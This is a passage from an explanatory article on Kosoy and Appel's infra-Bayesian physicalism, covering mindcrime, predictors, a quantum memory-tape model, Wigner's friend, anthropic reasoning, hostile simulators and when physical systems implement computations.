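The agent may not need certainty, though. Mixtures are allowed, so its prior can assign probability one half each to a liberal and a conservative hypothesis about the same calculator. If the agent runs the program itself, its loss is 0.9 under both. If it refrains, its worst-case loss is 0.9 under the liberal hypothesis and 0.2 under the conservative one, which average to 0.55. It therefore refrains, because the liberal hypothesis adds the same amount to both options and refraining does better under the conservative one. Even a small probability that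 the program isn't already running gives the agent a reason not to run it. On balance, the revision seems worth its drawbacks for an AI that has to act on human values, since a loss function that can't count suffering as bad is unsuitable for that purpose. But nobody has yet proved a learning guarantee for either version.

### Simulated suffering

The revision matters most for an agent that prefers some computations not to run. An AI could predict how a person would react to terrible news by simulating the person in detail. On the computationalist view, the simulated person suffers as much as a real one, whether the simulation runs on a supercomputer or within the AI's own reasoning. AI safety researchers call this harm *mindcrime*.

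The monotonicity principle prevents the AI from counting the simulation as a harm, but under the revision its loss function can assign a high loss to every α that determines the simulation's full output. The AI can still use general knowledge about people to conclude that the news would be upsetting. That conclusion narrows the possible outputs without determining the exact one, so α still contains many computational universes, and the suffering that a detailed simulation would involve need not take place. The AI would weigh the benefit of a more accurate prediction against the harm of running the computation that provides it.

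The designer still has to decide which programs count as suffering and how much of their output the world can settle before harm occurs. These judgments can be written into the loss function, but the framework doesn't offer guidance on how to make them.

Ogren also warns that avoiding mindcrime could prevent the agent from learning. An agent that doesn't know what a program does might refuse to run it in case it simulates someone in pain, and so never find out what the program does. Ogren suggests it may be necessary to make the agent indifferent to mindcrime on a single trusted computer. The agent could then experiment freely on that computer, but the loss function would not protect anyone simulated there.

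## Two tests: the ordinary agent and quantum mechanics

Kosoy and Appel's theory has no built-in boundary between an agent and its environment, but some problems do have one. A chess program that receives moves and returns moves comes close. Kosoy and Appel checked whether the theory gives the usual answers to such problems, as it should. A later test applied the theory to quantum mechanics, where physicists have disagreed for about a century over what happens when someone makes an observation. Both tests use the 2021 version of the bridge transform.

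### Translating a Cartesian agent

A *law* W gives a belief about the destiny for every policy. The law is *causal* if it amounts to a set of ordinary environments, in which each observation depends only on earlier actions and observations. To turn a causal law into a physicalist hypothesis, Kosoy and Appel consider only the agent's own program G, so that a computational universe is simply a policy. The physical states are the destinies. The agent is totally uncertain about its policy, and the law supplies the rest:

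Θ_W = ⊤_Γ ⋉ W.

The earlier agent rests or works, sees sun or rain, and then rests or works again. A policy specifies its action at the start and after each of the four possible histories, so there are 2⁵ = 32 policies. There are eight destinies. Suppose the chance of sun is 0.7 if the agent rests first and 0.5 if it works first. We can describe this environment by giving each destiny a weight: 0.7 for the two that begin "rest, sun", 0.3 for the two that begin "rest, rain", and 0.5 for each of the four that begin with work. The weights add up to 4, but each policy is compatible with only two destinies, whose weights add up to 1.

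Eight of the 32 policies are compatible with the destiny "rest, sun, work", and each gives it a weight of 0.7, so the bridge transform's test lets α contain all eight. These policies agree on the first action and on the action after "rest, sun", and they disagree everywhere else. Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 4.1 shows that this always happens for a causal law. The world runs G on exactly the histories that occur, apart from the smaller sets that downward closure adds.

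Corollary 4.3 draws the consequence for decisions. If L is an ordinary loss on destinies and L_phys is the selfish loss built from it, then for every policy π,

(Br(Θ_W) ∩ ⊤_C_fair(π))(L_phys) = W(π)(L),

where the left side leaves out the physical state. Suppose the chance of sun after resting lies anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, and resting twice has a loss of 0.1 in the sun and 0.4 in the rain. The ordinary worst case for an agent that always rests is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22. The physicalist calculation also gives 0.22, because the agent has one copy with a full life and a smaller α could only lower its loss.

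The corollary assumes that whatever the agent's computer reports about G is true of the policy the agent follows. In a causal law, an observation can't depend on what the policy would do at histories that haven't happened. Together, these conditions mean the computer can simulate the agent only on parts of its actual past.

### An agent with a computer

Corollary 4.5 extends the result to an agent whose computer also runs other programs, such as a primality test. A computational universe now consists of the other programs' outputs and the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel define a *Turing law*, which assigns each policy a joint belief about the destiny and the other programs. In each environment in the law, the belief about the other programs doesn't depend on the policy. For example, the agent can find out whether a number is prime, but its choice of policy can't affect the answer.

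Kosoy and Appel show that the true case lies between two extremes, one where the world settles the outputs of all the other programs and one where it settles none. A selfish loss depends only on where the world runs G, so both extremes give the ordinary expected loss. The proof therefore doesn't need to establish which of the other programs the world runs.

This works only if the other programs are not entangled with the agent. Suppose the agent is resting through a rainy day, with a loss of 0.4, and uses its computer to run a complete simulation of itself resting in the sun. In the Cartesian model, the simulation is just output on a screen, and the loss is still 0.4. In the physicalist model, the agent has two copies, and the better-off one has a loss of 0.1. Kosoy and Appel don't consider this a mistake, because they think an agent that simulates itself should expect to experience the simulation.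 The no-entanglement assumption excludes the cases where the two theories are meant to disagree.

### Simulated agents and other people's predictions

Predictors create a disagreement that Kosoy and Appel did not want. The translation fails for *pseudocausal* laws, which allow predictors as long as a bad policy has some chance of being exposed. If the predictor forecasts by running G, a selfish agent may incur the simulated copy's loss instead of its own.

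For example, suppose a fair coin decides which of two situations an agent faces. On heads, the agent finds $100 and may take it. On tails, a predictor runs G on "heads" and fines the agent $10,000 if the simulated copy takes the money. Let the loss be 0 for gaining $100, about 0.01 for breaking even, and 1 for paying the fine.

| Policy on heads | Ordinary expected loss | Selfish physicalist loss |
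|---|---|---|
| Take the $100 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 |
| Leave the $100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The ordinary agent leaves the money, but the physicalist agent takes it. On tails, the physicalist agent's best-off copy is the simulated one, which has found $100, so the fine that the real copy pays doesn't count.

Kosoy and Appel suggested two repairs and left both for later work. In the first, the predictor switches off each simulation as soon as it has its answer. Because the monotonicity principle makes death the worst outcome, a copy that stops early is no longer the best-off one and drops out of the calculation. This repair wouldn't automatically work in the 2025 version. The second is an unselfish loss function that counts only the copies in "baseline reality", outside any simulation. Because the framework doesn't distinguish a thing from a perfect simulation of it, the loss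 function would have to identify the baseline copies by the computations around them.

### A quantum agent with a memory tape

Kosoy told Filan that confusion about quantum mechanics seems to come from a poor understanding of metaphysics or epistemology. If the bridge transform is a good answer to naturalized induction, it should clear up some of that confusion.

In quantum mechanics, the state of a system is a vector of length 1. An *observable* is a possible measurement, and it divides the space of vectors into perpendicular parts, one for each possible result. The *Born rule* gives the probability of a result as the squared length of the state's component in the part for that result. Between measurements, the state changes by *unitary* evolution, which is reversible and preserves lengths. In the Copenhagen interpretation, a measurement interrupts this evolution and the state collapses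 onto the part for the observed result.

The model in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has no collapse. Its agent consists of a policy and a memory tape. At each step, the agent measures the environment in a fixed way and writes the result and its chosen action on the tape. The action then applies a unitary operation to the environment. Overwriting the tape would not be unitary, because it would destroy information. Instead, the agent adds each new symbol to the one already in the cell, wrapping around like hours on a clock, so that subtraction can undo the change. The agent and its environment therefore evolve together as one quantum system.

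A computational universe is again a policy, and the agent is totally uncertain about it. A physical state lists a result for every observable of the joint system at every time, including observables that nobody measures. For each policy, the Born rule fixes the probabilities of each observable's results separately. The hypothesis doesn't constrain how the results of different observables are correlated. If two observables each behave like a fair coin, their results may always match, never match or be independent. Kosoy considers this natural because quantum mechanics gives no joint probabilities for observables that can't be measured together.

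The bridge transform works on finite sets, but there are infinitely many observables. The model therefore applies the transform to every finite collection of observables and keeps only what all the resulting beliefs allow. By the refinement property, adding an observable can only narrow the belief.

### A case where the probabilities differ

The theory does not reproduce Copenhagen exactly. A single qubit, the smallest quantum system, is enough to refute both Claim 4.15 and Claim 4.17. The first states that if the Copenhagen probability of a history is p, then the greatest probability that no copy of the agent lives through it is 1 − p. The second states that the agent never has to have two copies with different histories.

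The qubit starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The agent measures it once and lifts its left or right hand. Write LR for the policy "left after 0, right after 1", and 0L for the state in which the tape records a 0 and a left hand. The joint state after the step is then

- (0L + 1L)/√2 for LL,
- (0L + 1R)/√2 for LR,
- (0R + 1L)/√2 for RL,
- (0R + 1R)/√2 for RR.

One observable has the results "yes" and "no", where "yes" corresponds to the vector (3·0L − 0R + 1L + 1R)/√12. For LL, the component along this vector is (3 + 1)/√24, and its square is 16/24 = 2/3. For RL and RR, the terms cancel, so the component is 0.

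| Policy | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| LR | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| RL | 0 | 1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

A "yes" never occurs if G lifts its right hand after a 0, so a "yes" shows that G lifts its left hand after a 0. If the agent follows LL, a "yes" occurs with probability 2/3. The greatest probability that no copy sees a 0 is therefore at most 1/3, while the Copenhagen interpretation gives 1/2.

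Other observables lower the figure further. The best measurement for telling LL from RL leaves an overlap of 1 − √3/2, or about 0.134, and a different measurement can tell LL from RR perfectly. The figure's exact value is also 1 − √3/2. By symmetry, the greatest probability that no copy sees a 1 is the same. The probability that either failure happens is at most the sum of the two, about 0.27, so both copies exist with a probability of at least 0.73.

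The extra copies appear because the observable depends on the whole superposition. It is a joint observable of the qubit and the agent's memory, and its result can depend on what G does after a 0 even though the state also contains a branch in which the agent saw a 1. Nobody could make such a measurement on a person in practice, but in this model every observable has a result.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests that both claims may become true in the limit of very many available actions, but nobody has proved this.

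### How far the probabilities can differ

Theorem 4.19 gives a weaker result that does hold. Let E be a set of complete histories with Copenhagen probability p under the agent's policy, and let U(E) be the greatest probability that no copy of the agent lives through any history in E. Then

1 − √(p(2 − p)) ≤ U(E) ≤ 1 − p.

The qubit has p = ½ and reaches the lower bound, since 1 − √(½ × 3/2) = 1 − √3/2.

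The upper bound follows from the first test. If the only observable is the memory tape at the end, the agent faces an ordinary causal law, and by Proposition 4.1 the world runs G on exactly the history the tape records. This gives 1 − p, and adding observables can only reduce it.

The lower bound comes from comparing the agent's policy with another that differs only on histories in E. The two final states share a component of squared length 1 − p, and their remaining components are perpendicular. For any measurement, the two outcome distributions therefore differ by at most √(1 − (1 − p)²) = √(p(2 − p)) in total variation distance. The remaining probability can go to cases where the world is compatible with both policies, and in those cases the world doesn't run G on E.

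The least probability that some copy lives through E is 1 − U(E), which the theorem limits as follows:

| Copenhagen probability p | Least probability that some copy exists |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | between 0.000001 and 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | between 0.01 and 0.14 |
| 0.5 | between 0.5 and 0.87 |
| 0.99 | between 0.99 and 0.99995 |

The two theories can differ by a large factor on a single unlikely event, but the difference hardly matters for long experiments. If an agent measures 1,000 fair quantum coins, the Copenhagen probability of at most 400 or at least 600 heads is about 3 in 10 billion. By the theorem, the guaranteed probability of a copy with such a record is at most about 2 in 100,000. An agent that tests the Born rule with more and more data should therefore expect to confirm it.

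The theorem limits only what the agent can be sure of. The 2021 transform never rules out extra copies. Kosoy explained to Filan that an agent obeying the monotonicity principle plans for the case where the fewest computations run, as if the universe ran only those that the Born rule requires.

The infra-Bayesian account also differs from Copenhagen in how it treats unfinished histories. In ordinary probability, the chance of a partial history equals the total chance of all its continuations. In the infra-Bayesian account, the greatest probability that no copy reaches a certain point can be lower than the greatest probability that no copy lives through any continuation of it, so a branch can, loosely speaking, disappear.

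### Losses and the best-off copy

The agent's expected losses can differ from the Copenhagen values too, which refutes Claim 4.24. Suppose the qubit agent's loss is 0 if it sees a 0 and 1 if it sees a 1. Its expected loss under Copenhagen is ½. The selfish physicalist loss is 0 whenever some copy sees a 0, so the worst-case expected loss is 0.134.

One might worry that such an agent would stop trying, since some copy of it is bound to be lucky. Theorem 4.26 shows that over many steps luck doesn't help much. Let the agent incur a loss at each of N steps, and let L_C(π) and L_P(π) be the expected total losses of policy π under Copenhagen and under the physicalist theory. If L_C* is the lowest Copenhagen loss of any policy, then

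L_C* − o(N) ≤ L_P(π) ≤ L_C(π),

where o(N) stands for a term that becomes negligible compared with N. A history whose total loss falls far below L_C* is so improbable under Copenhagen that, by the bounds above, the agent can't count on a copy that lives through it. The best achievable average loss per step is therefore the same under both theories in the long run.

The theorem requires that each observation completely determine the environment's state, and that the agent be able to get from any such state to any other. If the qubit stays in the state the agent first observes, the first result determines the loss at every later step. The gap between the two theories then grows in proportion to N. Even so, the same policies remain optimal in the long run, because nothing the agent does can change the first result.

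### Wigner's friend

The physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory while Wigner treats the whole laboratory as a quantum system. Suppose the particle starts in an equal superposition of "up" and "down". After the friend measures it, Wigner describes the laboratory as a superposition of "up, and the friend saw up" and "down, and the friend saw down". He can make a measurement that is certain to give "plus" for this state. But if the friend believes that the state collapsed when she looked, she expects Wigner to get "plus" or "minus" with equal probability.

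*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* turns this into a decision. Suppose the friend can flip a switch after looking at the particle, and if she flips it every time, Wigner gets neither "plus" nor "minus". Her loss is 0 if Wigner gets "plus", 1 if he gets "minus", and 0.3 otherwise.

| Friend's policy | Expected loss if the state collapsed | Expected loss without collapse |
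|---|---|---|
| Never flip the switch | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always flip the switch | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A friend who believes in collapse always flips the switch. The physicalist friend never does, because if she leaves it alone, the world is certain to contain a Wigner who observes "plus". Kosoy expects all agents to have consistent beliefs in such situations, but this is the only one anyone has checked.

Kosoy described Copenhagen as giving contradictory beliefs to Wigner and the friend. A commenter replied that the two disagree only about when the collapse occurred, not about what either of them measures, so Copenhagen remains consistent as a tool for predicting observations as long as nobody treats collapse as a real process. This is a fair defence of Copenhagen as a set of instructions for one observer. But the friend still can't use it to decide whether to flip the switch, because she has to predict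 Wigner's result, and her prediction depends on whether she applies the collapse.

### Comparison with other interpretations

Kosoy accepts that the Copenhagen interpretation is enough for someone who wants only the probabilities of their own observations. An agent that cares about anything else needs to know what exists when it isn't looking, and Copenhagen doesn't define an expected loss over unobserved things.

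The *many-worlds* interpretation does describe an unobserved reality. The state never collapses, and every possible result occurs in some branch. Kosoy objects that it has no rule of its own for the probability of a sequence of observations, so its defenders must either borrow Copenhagen's rule or call some branches more real than others. The same commenter answered that "many worlds" covers several theories, and that the Born rule already supplies weights when the parts of a superposition can still interfere with each other. The commenter agreed that it's unclear how to weight the branches after *decoherence*, the process by which they stop interfering.

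Defining an agent's utility directly on quantum states would avoid probabilities of observations, but Kosoy points out that this brings back the ontological crisis, and that de Blanc's translation method doesn't apply because a quantum state space isn't the kind of model it requires.

The *de Broglie–Bohm* interpretation adds particles that have definite positions and are guided by the quantum state. It gives definite probabilities for observations, but only if every observation depends on positions alone, and Kosoy doubts that this holds even for humans. It also needs a preferred frame of reference, contrary to the spirit of special relativity. The physicalist model favours no observable, and its supporters expect it to extend to relativistic physics, though nobody has done this.

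In 2022, before the details were in place, Kosoy told Filan that the new picture contained no multiverse. There would be one universe with ordinary randomness, and an agent would have several copies only if it performed strange quantum experiments on itself. Because Claim 4.17 failed, Kosoy now describes a middle position in which several branches can coexist, as in many-worlds, but only some of the possible branches exist, according to definite probabilities.

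Kosoy's view of locality has also softened. In 2022, Kosoy called the picture "absolutely not local". After *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* appeared, a reader asked how probabilities could represent interference. Kosoy replied that de Broglie–Bohm already does this, and that Bell's inequality rules out such theories only if they are local, meaning that no influence travels faster than light. Bell's argument also assumes single probability distributions and a single world. The new framework has neither, so Kosoy thinks it could be local in some sense but sees no strong reason to believe it is.

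The model assumes the Born rule for every observable, so it doesn't explain the rule. It adds a way to get from the separate probabilities for each observable to an agent's experiences, without giving measurement a special role. Kosoy and the commenter disagree about whether this is a complete account of reality. Kosoy holds that information about computations is fundamentally all there is. The commenter objects that the same information can take different forms, and that reading a wine's label differs from drinking the wine.

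### What the quantum model leaves out

The model still divides the world into an agent and an environment, the division that physicalism was supposed to remove. It also postulates that the agent's policy affects how the world evolves. A more realistic version would start from a description of physics with no agent in it, and consider a much richer set of programs, including ones that calculate the digits of physical quantities. The link between G and the world would then have to follow from an account of how the agent comes to exist, which *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls a "theory of origin" and which nobody has formalised.

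Kosoy considers the result a milestone because it wasn't obvious beforehand that the approach would work, but adds that it needs rechecking for the non-monotonic version of the framework. The recheck could affect the model's basic definition as well as its theorems. Both the way the model combines infinitely many observables and the proof of the upper bound rely on each new observable narrowing the agent's belief. The conservative bridge transform of 2025 doesn't guarantee this narrowing.

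## Which problems of embedded agency are answered

Kosoy and Appel built the framework to fix the problems they saw in Cartesian agents, and in 2021 they returned to those problems and offered answers to most of them. Ogren later added decision theory and embedded agency to the list, and argued that a solution to one of these problems would be unlikely to solve the others by accident. The strength of this argument depends on how well supported each answer is, and few of the answers rest on theorems.

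### The privileged observer

A Cartesian agent needs perhaps 20 extra bits to express the towel hypothesis, that the fine-structure constant changes when all the pixels go black. A physicalist hypothesis describes the world without giving the camera any special role. Making the laws of physics depend on the camera would therefore require specifying the camera in terms of fields or particles, which takes far more bits.

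The hypothesis could take a shortcut and state that the constant changes once the world runs the agent's program G on a history of black pixels. But it would then have to include G, which would make it longer by about the length of G. If G is a million bits long, the weight of the exception relative to ordinary physics falls from about a millionth to about 2^(−1,000,000), which is too small for any realistic stake to make the agent act on it.

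This argument has not been proved as a theorem. It assumes a simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses, and Kosoy and Appel left that prior undefined. The protection also depends on the length of G's description, so an agent whose prior gives G a short description would have hardly any protection.

### The agent's own origin

A physicalist hypothesis may contain zero, one or several copies of the agent, so the agent can favour theories that explain why it exists.

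In the earlier example, one theory implies that intelligent life arises on one in ten planets like ours, and the other on one in a million. Suppose the theories have equal prior probability and there is only one such planet. The agent must choose between plans A and B. If the agent exists, A's loss is 0.5 lower than B's under the common-life theory and 0.5 higher under the rare-life theory. If the agent doesn't exist, both plans have the same loss. Weighted by the prior, A's expected advantage under the common-life theory is ½ × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025, while B's under the rare-life theory is ½ × 0.000001 × 0.5 = 0.00000025. The agent therefore chooses A, just as it would if it had updated on its own existence and shifted the odds towards the common-life theory by a factor of 100,000.

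In simple cases like this one, the answer follows directly from the decision rule.

### Counting copies

Suppose one theory predicts that the universe contains one person exactly like you, and another predicts ten. Some philosophers would leave the odds between the theories unchanged, and others would multiply the odds of the ten-person theory by ten. Multiplying is notorious because, if physicists were undecided between two cosmologies and one contained a trillion times as many people in your situation, you could declare it a trillion times as likely without doing an experiment.

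Kosoy told Filan that for a physicalist agent the number of identical copies doesn't matter and isn't well defined. Two servers running the same AI in separate rooms look like two copies, and they presumably remain two if someone moves them into the same room. But an engineer could also build one computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors from cosmic rays, or one with wires twice as thick. Kosoy sees no general rule for deciding where two copies become one. On this view, the agent with a given history exists, doesn't exist, or exists with some probability.

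The thick wires show that any rule for counting copies would be partly arbitrary, but they don't show that the number of copies can't matter. There are heaps, even though nobody can say how many grains make one. The question of whether the number matters can't be posed in the framework, because the manifest facts α don't record how many times the world runs G. Two identical copies can make a difference only indirectly, for instance if they talk to each other and the agent cares about the computation that represents their conversation.

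The number of *chances* to exist does matter, however. Suppose a hypothesis contains N planets, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of running G on the agent's exact history:

| Number of planets N | Probability that at least one runs G on this history |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000001 |
| 1 million | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 0.63 |
| 10 billion | 0.99995 |
| 1 trillion | 1, to many decimal places |

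When N is well below a billion planets, the hypothesis's influence grows almost in proportion to N. In this range, the agent therefore favours crowded cosmologies over sparse ones, much as the philosophers who multiply do. Above about ten billion, extra planets add almost nothing to the hypothesis's influence.

Radford Neal's older approach to anthropic reasoning (reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer) behaves similarly. Nick Bostrom proposed that you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, but the choice of class is arbitrary. Neal's alternative uses no such class and takes as evidence the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists. According to Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, this works well for small finite cases but runs into problems in a sufficiently large multiverse. In a large enough world, someone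 with your memories almost certainly exists whichever theory is true, so the evidence no longer distinguishes between theories.

### Worlds where everything happens

Kosoy and Appel give a partial answer for very large worlds. If a hypothesis implies that the world runs the agent's program G on every possible sequence of observations, then under that hypothesis the agent's choice makes little difference to the loss. The hypothesis therefore has little influence on what the agent chooses.

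Suppose the agent can pull one of two levers and then sees either a green lamp (loss 0) or a red lamp (loss 1). Under an ordinary hypothesis, the left lever gives green with probability 0.9 and the right lever with probability 0.2. Under the hypothesis that everything happens, some copies see green and others see red whichever lever the agent pulls. The selfish loss from 2021 counts only the best-off copy, so under this hypothesis it is 0 for both levers. Only the ordinary hypothesis affects the decision, so the agent pulls the left lever.

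This depends on the loss function. If the loss depended on which lever the agent pulled and not on what it saw, the hypothesis that everything happens would keep its full influence. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge such exceptions but consider them contrived.

The case is harder if the universe really is so large that every history occurs somewhere. The agent would then ignore the true hypothesis and act as if it lived in a smaller world. This would not increase its loss, as measured by its own loss function, because no choice would have made a difference, but a person in that universe who pulled the wrong lever and saw red might not find that reassuring.

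### Hostile simulators

Hostile simulators have an advantage against a Cartesian agent because the hypothesis that the agent is an ordinary machine needs a long bridge rule. Physicalist hypotheses have no bridge rules, which removes that handicap. Kosoy and Appel conclude that such attacks are still possible, but the hostile hypotheses should no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one.

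With a smaller gap, it would be practical for the agent to limit itself to irreversible steps that are acceptable under all its plausible hypotheses. With a gap of 2^100, hardly any step would pass this test, but with a gap of 1,000, far fewer hypotheses could rule a step out. Nobody has calculated the real gap, so we don't know whether this defence is practical.

Waiting for the simulators to make a mistake isn't enough because, as Filan pointed out, they could make the agent expect a disaster if it ever departs from a certain policy. An agent that complies never finds out that the threat was empty. Kosoy agreed that this makes the problem worse for agents that act than for systems that only forecast. The requirement of agreement would still help, because the true hypothesis predicts no such disaster, even if the agent never tests the threat.

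Kosoy also conjectured that physicalist agents in the same universe obey a version of Aumann's agreement theorem, since none of them gives its own viewpoint a special status. If they do, an AI could conclude that it was in a simulation only if its designers, given the same evidence, would conclude this too. Kosoy described the conjecture to Filan as something to prove in the future.

### Where the bridge transform adds little

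Filan also asked about four other problems that researchers often group with embedded agency. Kosoy credited most of the progress on them to infra-Bayesianism, usually combined with Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent can run programs on a computer.

| Problem | What infra-Bayesianism offers | What the bridge transform adds |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty: not knowing the output of a program | Knightian uncertainty about the output, which the agent can resolve by running the program | Nothing about the uncertainty itself, but a use for it in finding which programs the world runs |
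| Logical counterfactuals: supposing that a program has a certain output | Conjunction of the belief with that output | A need for more care in defining what the agent supposes about itself |
| Self-modification: predicting the effects of building a smarter successor | Hypotheses about a successor that the agent can't fully simulate | Little, at least in simple models |
| Games between agents that read each other's code | The methods that already handle predictors | Something like a better prior |

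Some of these answers are more developed than others. Conjunction is an exact operation, and Gelb's theorem covers a class of repeated problems with predictors. But Kosoy said there was no good solution yet for games between agents that read each other's code, and expected one to come from studying Cartesian agents. Kosoy also claimed only that an infra-Bayesian agent can reason about self-modification, which does not prove that it would modify itself wisely.

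Kosoy expects physicalism to matter when a problem depends on the prior. One example is a bargain between agents who live in separate universes and can't communicate. One likes apples but lives where bananas grow best, and the other likes bananas but lives where apples grow best. If each cares about fruit in the other's universe, both gain if each grows what the other likes. To make this bargain, each has to work out that the other exists and decide how much weight to give the other's universe. A designer can write these answers into a toy model, but a real agent would have to get them from its prior.

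### Does a universal prior already contain physicalism?

AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, so one could argue that it already contains the physicalist view and that AIXI will adopt this view if it predicts well. Kosoy and Appel accept part of this argument, since a selfish physicalist agent is equivalent to a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior.

They reply that this prior would have to contain the agent's source code, which AIXI doesn't have in finite form. If a hypothesis contains several copies of the agent with different histories, the prior must also contain the loss function, because that function determines which copy counts.

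A computable agent has finite source code, but Kosoy and Appel cite a result that an agent's intelligence, measured against the Solomonoff prior, can't exceed the length of the shortest program for it. A highly intelligent agent therefore has a long program and gives the physicalist view a correspondingly small weight. If the program is a million bits long, the agent may need a million bits of evidence to offset that small weight.

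That is a lot of data, but it is finite. The reply therefore shows only that a computable Cartesian agent starts with a strong bias against physicalism, not that the agent could never learn it. The bias may also be smaller for an agent with its own computer. Kosoy gave Filan the toy example of an AIXI whose computer includes a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. That computer could run AIXI as a short program, so a physicalist hypothesis could refer to AIXI without becoming much longer.

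The bias also works in the other direction. Translating a Cartesian hypothesis into physicalist terms requires the agent's source code, so an intelligent physicalist agent gives little weight to the view that it is separate from the physical world. Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring the length of every hypothesis relative to the agent's own code, which the agent could obtain by quining. For selfish agents, the two views would then start with roughly equal weight. But this would also give every hypothesis a short name for G, so the towel hypothesis would probably have a short description again.

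### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

A second objection, from Proposition 2.7, is that the manifest facts seem to depend on an agent's beliefs as well as on the world. Suppose Ann has proved that an eleven-digit number is prime, but Ben hasn't checked. If they describe only their surroundings, which contain no calculators, Ann concludes that the world runs the primality test, while Ben concludes that it may not.

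Kosoy and Appel reply that Ben's description of the world has to include Ann. If he knows that she reasons correctly, his hypothesis should contain the pairs (0, Ann believes the number is composite) and (1, Ann believes it is prime). Ann's belief is then as informative to him as a working calculator's screen, so he also concludes that the world runs the test. A physical state can cover all of time, so he would reach the same conclusion if he knew that she would settle the question next year.

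This answer doesn't cover estimates. Suppose Ann hasn't checked the number either, but estimates from the frequency of primes that it has a probability between 0.03 and 0.05 of being prime. As with the broken calculator, she must then assign a probability of at least 0.98 to the test running. But she would have made the same estimate if the number had been composite, so nothing in her brain depends on the answer. Ben, who is totally uncertain about the output, can examine her as closely as he likes and still conclude that the test may not be running. They can agree if Ann sets her estimate aside, but their agreement then depends on a rule about which beliefs to feed into the transform.

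The question matters in practice because an AI that shares a person's loss function will still pursue different outcomes if it disagrees with that person about which computations are running. Kosoy also told Filan that a shared answer would help get an AI to report honestly what it knows. Demski had asked what honesty could mean if the AI and the person each describe the world from their own point of view. Kosoy suggests that both could still talk about which programs are running and what those programs output.

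### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers debate the related question of when a physical system implements a computation. On the *simple mapping account*, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, a system implements a computation if its states can be matched to the computation's states so that both go through the same sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives the example of a rock in the morning sun whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label T and T+2 as 0, and T+1 and T+3 as 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101. A NOT gate that receives its own output as input goes through the same sequence, so on this account the rock implements the gate. Putnam and John Searle concluded from such arguments that almost any object implements almost any computation, which would make it trivial to say that something runs a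 program.

David Chalmers and Jack Copeland reply that to implement a computation, a system must also be disposed to behave correctly in circumstances that don't arise. The rock fails because a rock at temperature T may cool down instead if it is evening. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about multiplication. A system that gets 3 × 3 = 9 right once doesn't implement multiplication unless it would also give the right answers for other inputs. This is puzzling because two systems can then do exactly the same things and still compute different things.

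The bridge transform also relies on counterfactuals, but it varies a program's output and keeps the input fixed. By this test, a floor with seven rows of nine tiles counts as running 7 × 9 even though it can't multiply any other numbers. This avoids the puzzle of how abilities a system never uses could affect which programs it runs.

The rock doesn't pass the bridge transform's test for an arbitrary program. Someone who knows that a number is prime can label the rock's temperatures to encode the answer. But if the number had been composite, the rock would have warmed up the same way, and only the labels would have differed. As with the calculator stuck at 0, whether the rock runs the primality test is undetermined under the 2021 transform, and under the 2025 version it doesn't. Copeland similarly objects that Putnam's mappings are illegitimate because one constructs them only after the computation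 is known.

However, a hypothesis could reintroduce arbitrary labels. An agent might believe that a rock's next 20 readings encode the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, according to some table of labels. If each answer had even odds, a hypothesis whose table turns out to be right gains a factor of 2 in weight for every answer. But an arbitrary table takes about 20 bits to write down, so a simplicity prior reduces the hypothesis's weight by about the same total factor, and it never gains an overall advantage. The reply to Putnam and Searle therefore depends on the transform and on the simplicity prior, the same undefined prior that the towel argument needs.

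Work on neural networks also suggests that some limit on complexity is necessary. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a result by Sutter and colleagues that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if the mapping only has to respect cause and effect.

If an agent's hypothesis includes the laws of motion, a thrown rock's path has to match the output of any program that correctly calculates it. By the bridge transform's test, the world therefore runs that program. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) uses a stricter test and argues that the rock doesn't compute its path. It argues that computing requires, among other things, a physically organised way to write information in and read it out, and that without one, an observer is only projecting the computation onto the rock.

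This is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *limited pancomputationalism*, the view that every physical system performs some computations, which depend on its objective properties. Critics object that this view puts rocks in the same category as computers, and that a single system would perform indefinitely many computations, since one can model the same galaxy with longer or shorter time steps. Kosoy and Appel can accept both consequences because their agent needs to know which outputs the world determines, not which objects count as computers.

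The permissiveness matters more for what an agent values. Suppose a book lists how a person would respond to various situations, and its entries depend on the outputs of a program that represents the person. By the bridge transform's test, the world runs that program on those situations, even if nothing went through the program's steps. On Chalmers's account, the world might not run it, because the physical system must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation. A designer who agrees with Chalmers could add programs that output the intermediate steps and make the loss depend on those as well.

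*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the framework as a formal version of the view that a thing exists if the universe runs a certain computation, anywhere and in any way. In a forum discussion with Kosoy, one sceptic called the framework a plausible guess but was not convinced that the universe has an assignment of outputs to programs as well as a physical state. The sceptic wanted a theory that could resolve confusions such as whether people start running a different algorithm when they drink alcohol. Kosoy replied that intuitions are useful evidence, but that explaining them involves many messy details of human psychology. Kosoy prefers to ask whether a philosophical claim leads to an elegant mathematical theory that meets reasonable requirements and fits with other well-supported theories.

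## What has been proved about learning and computing

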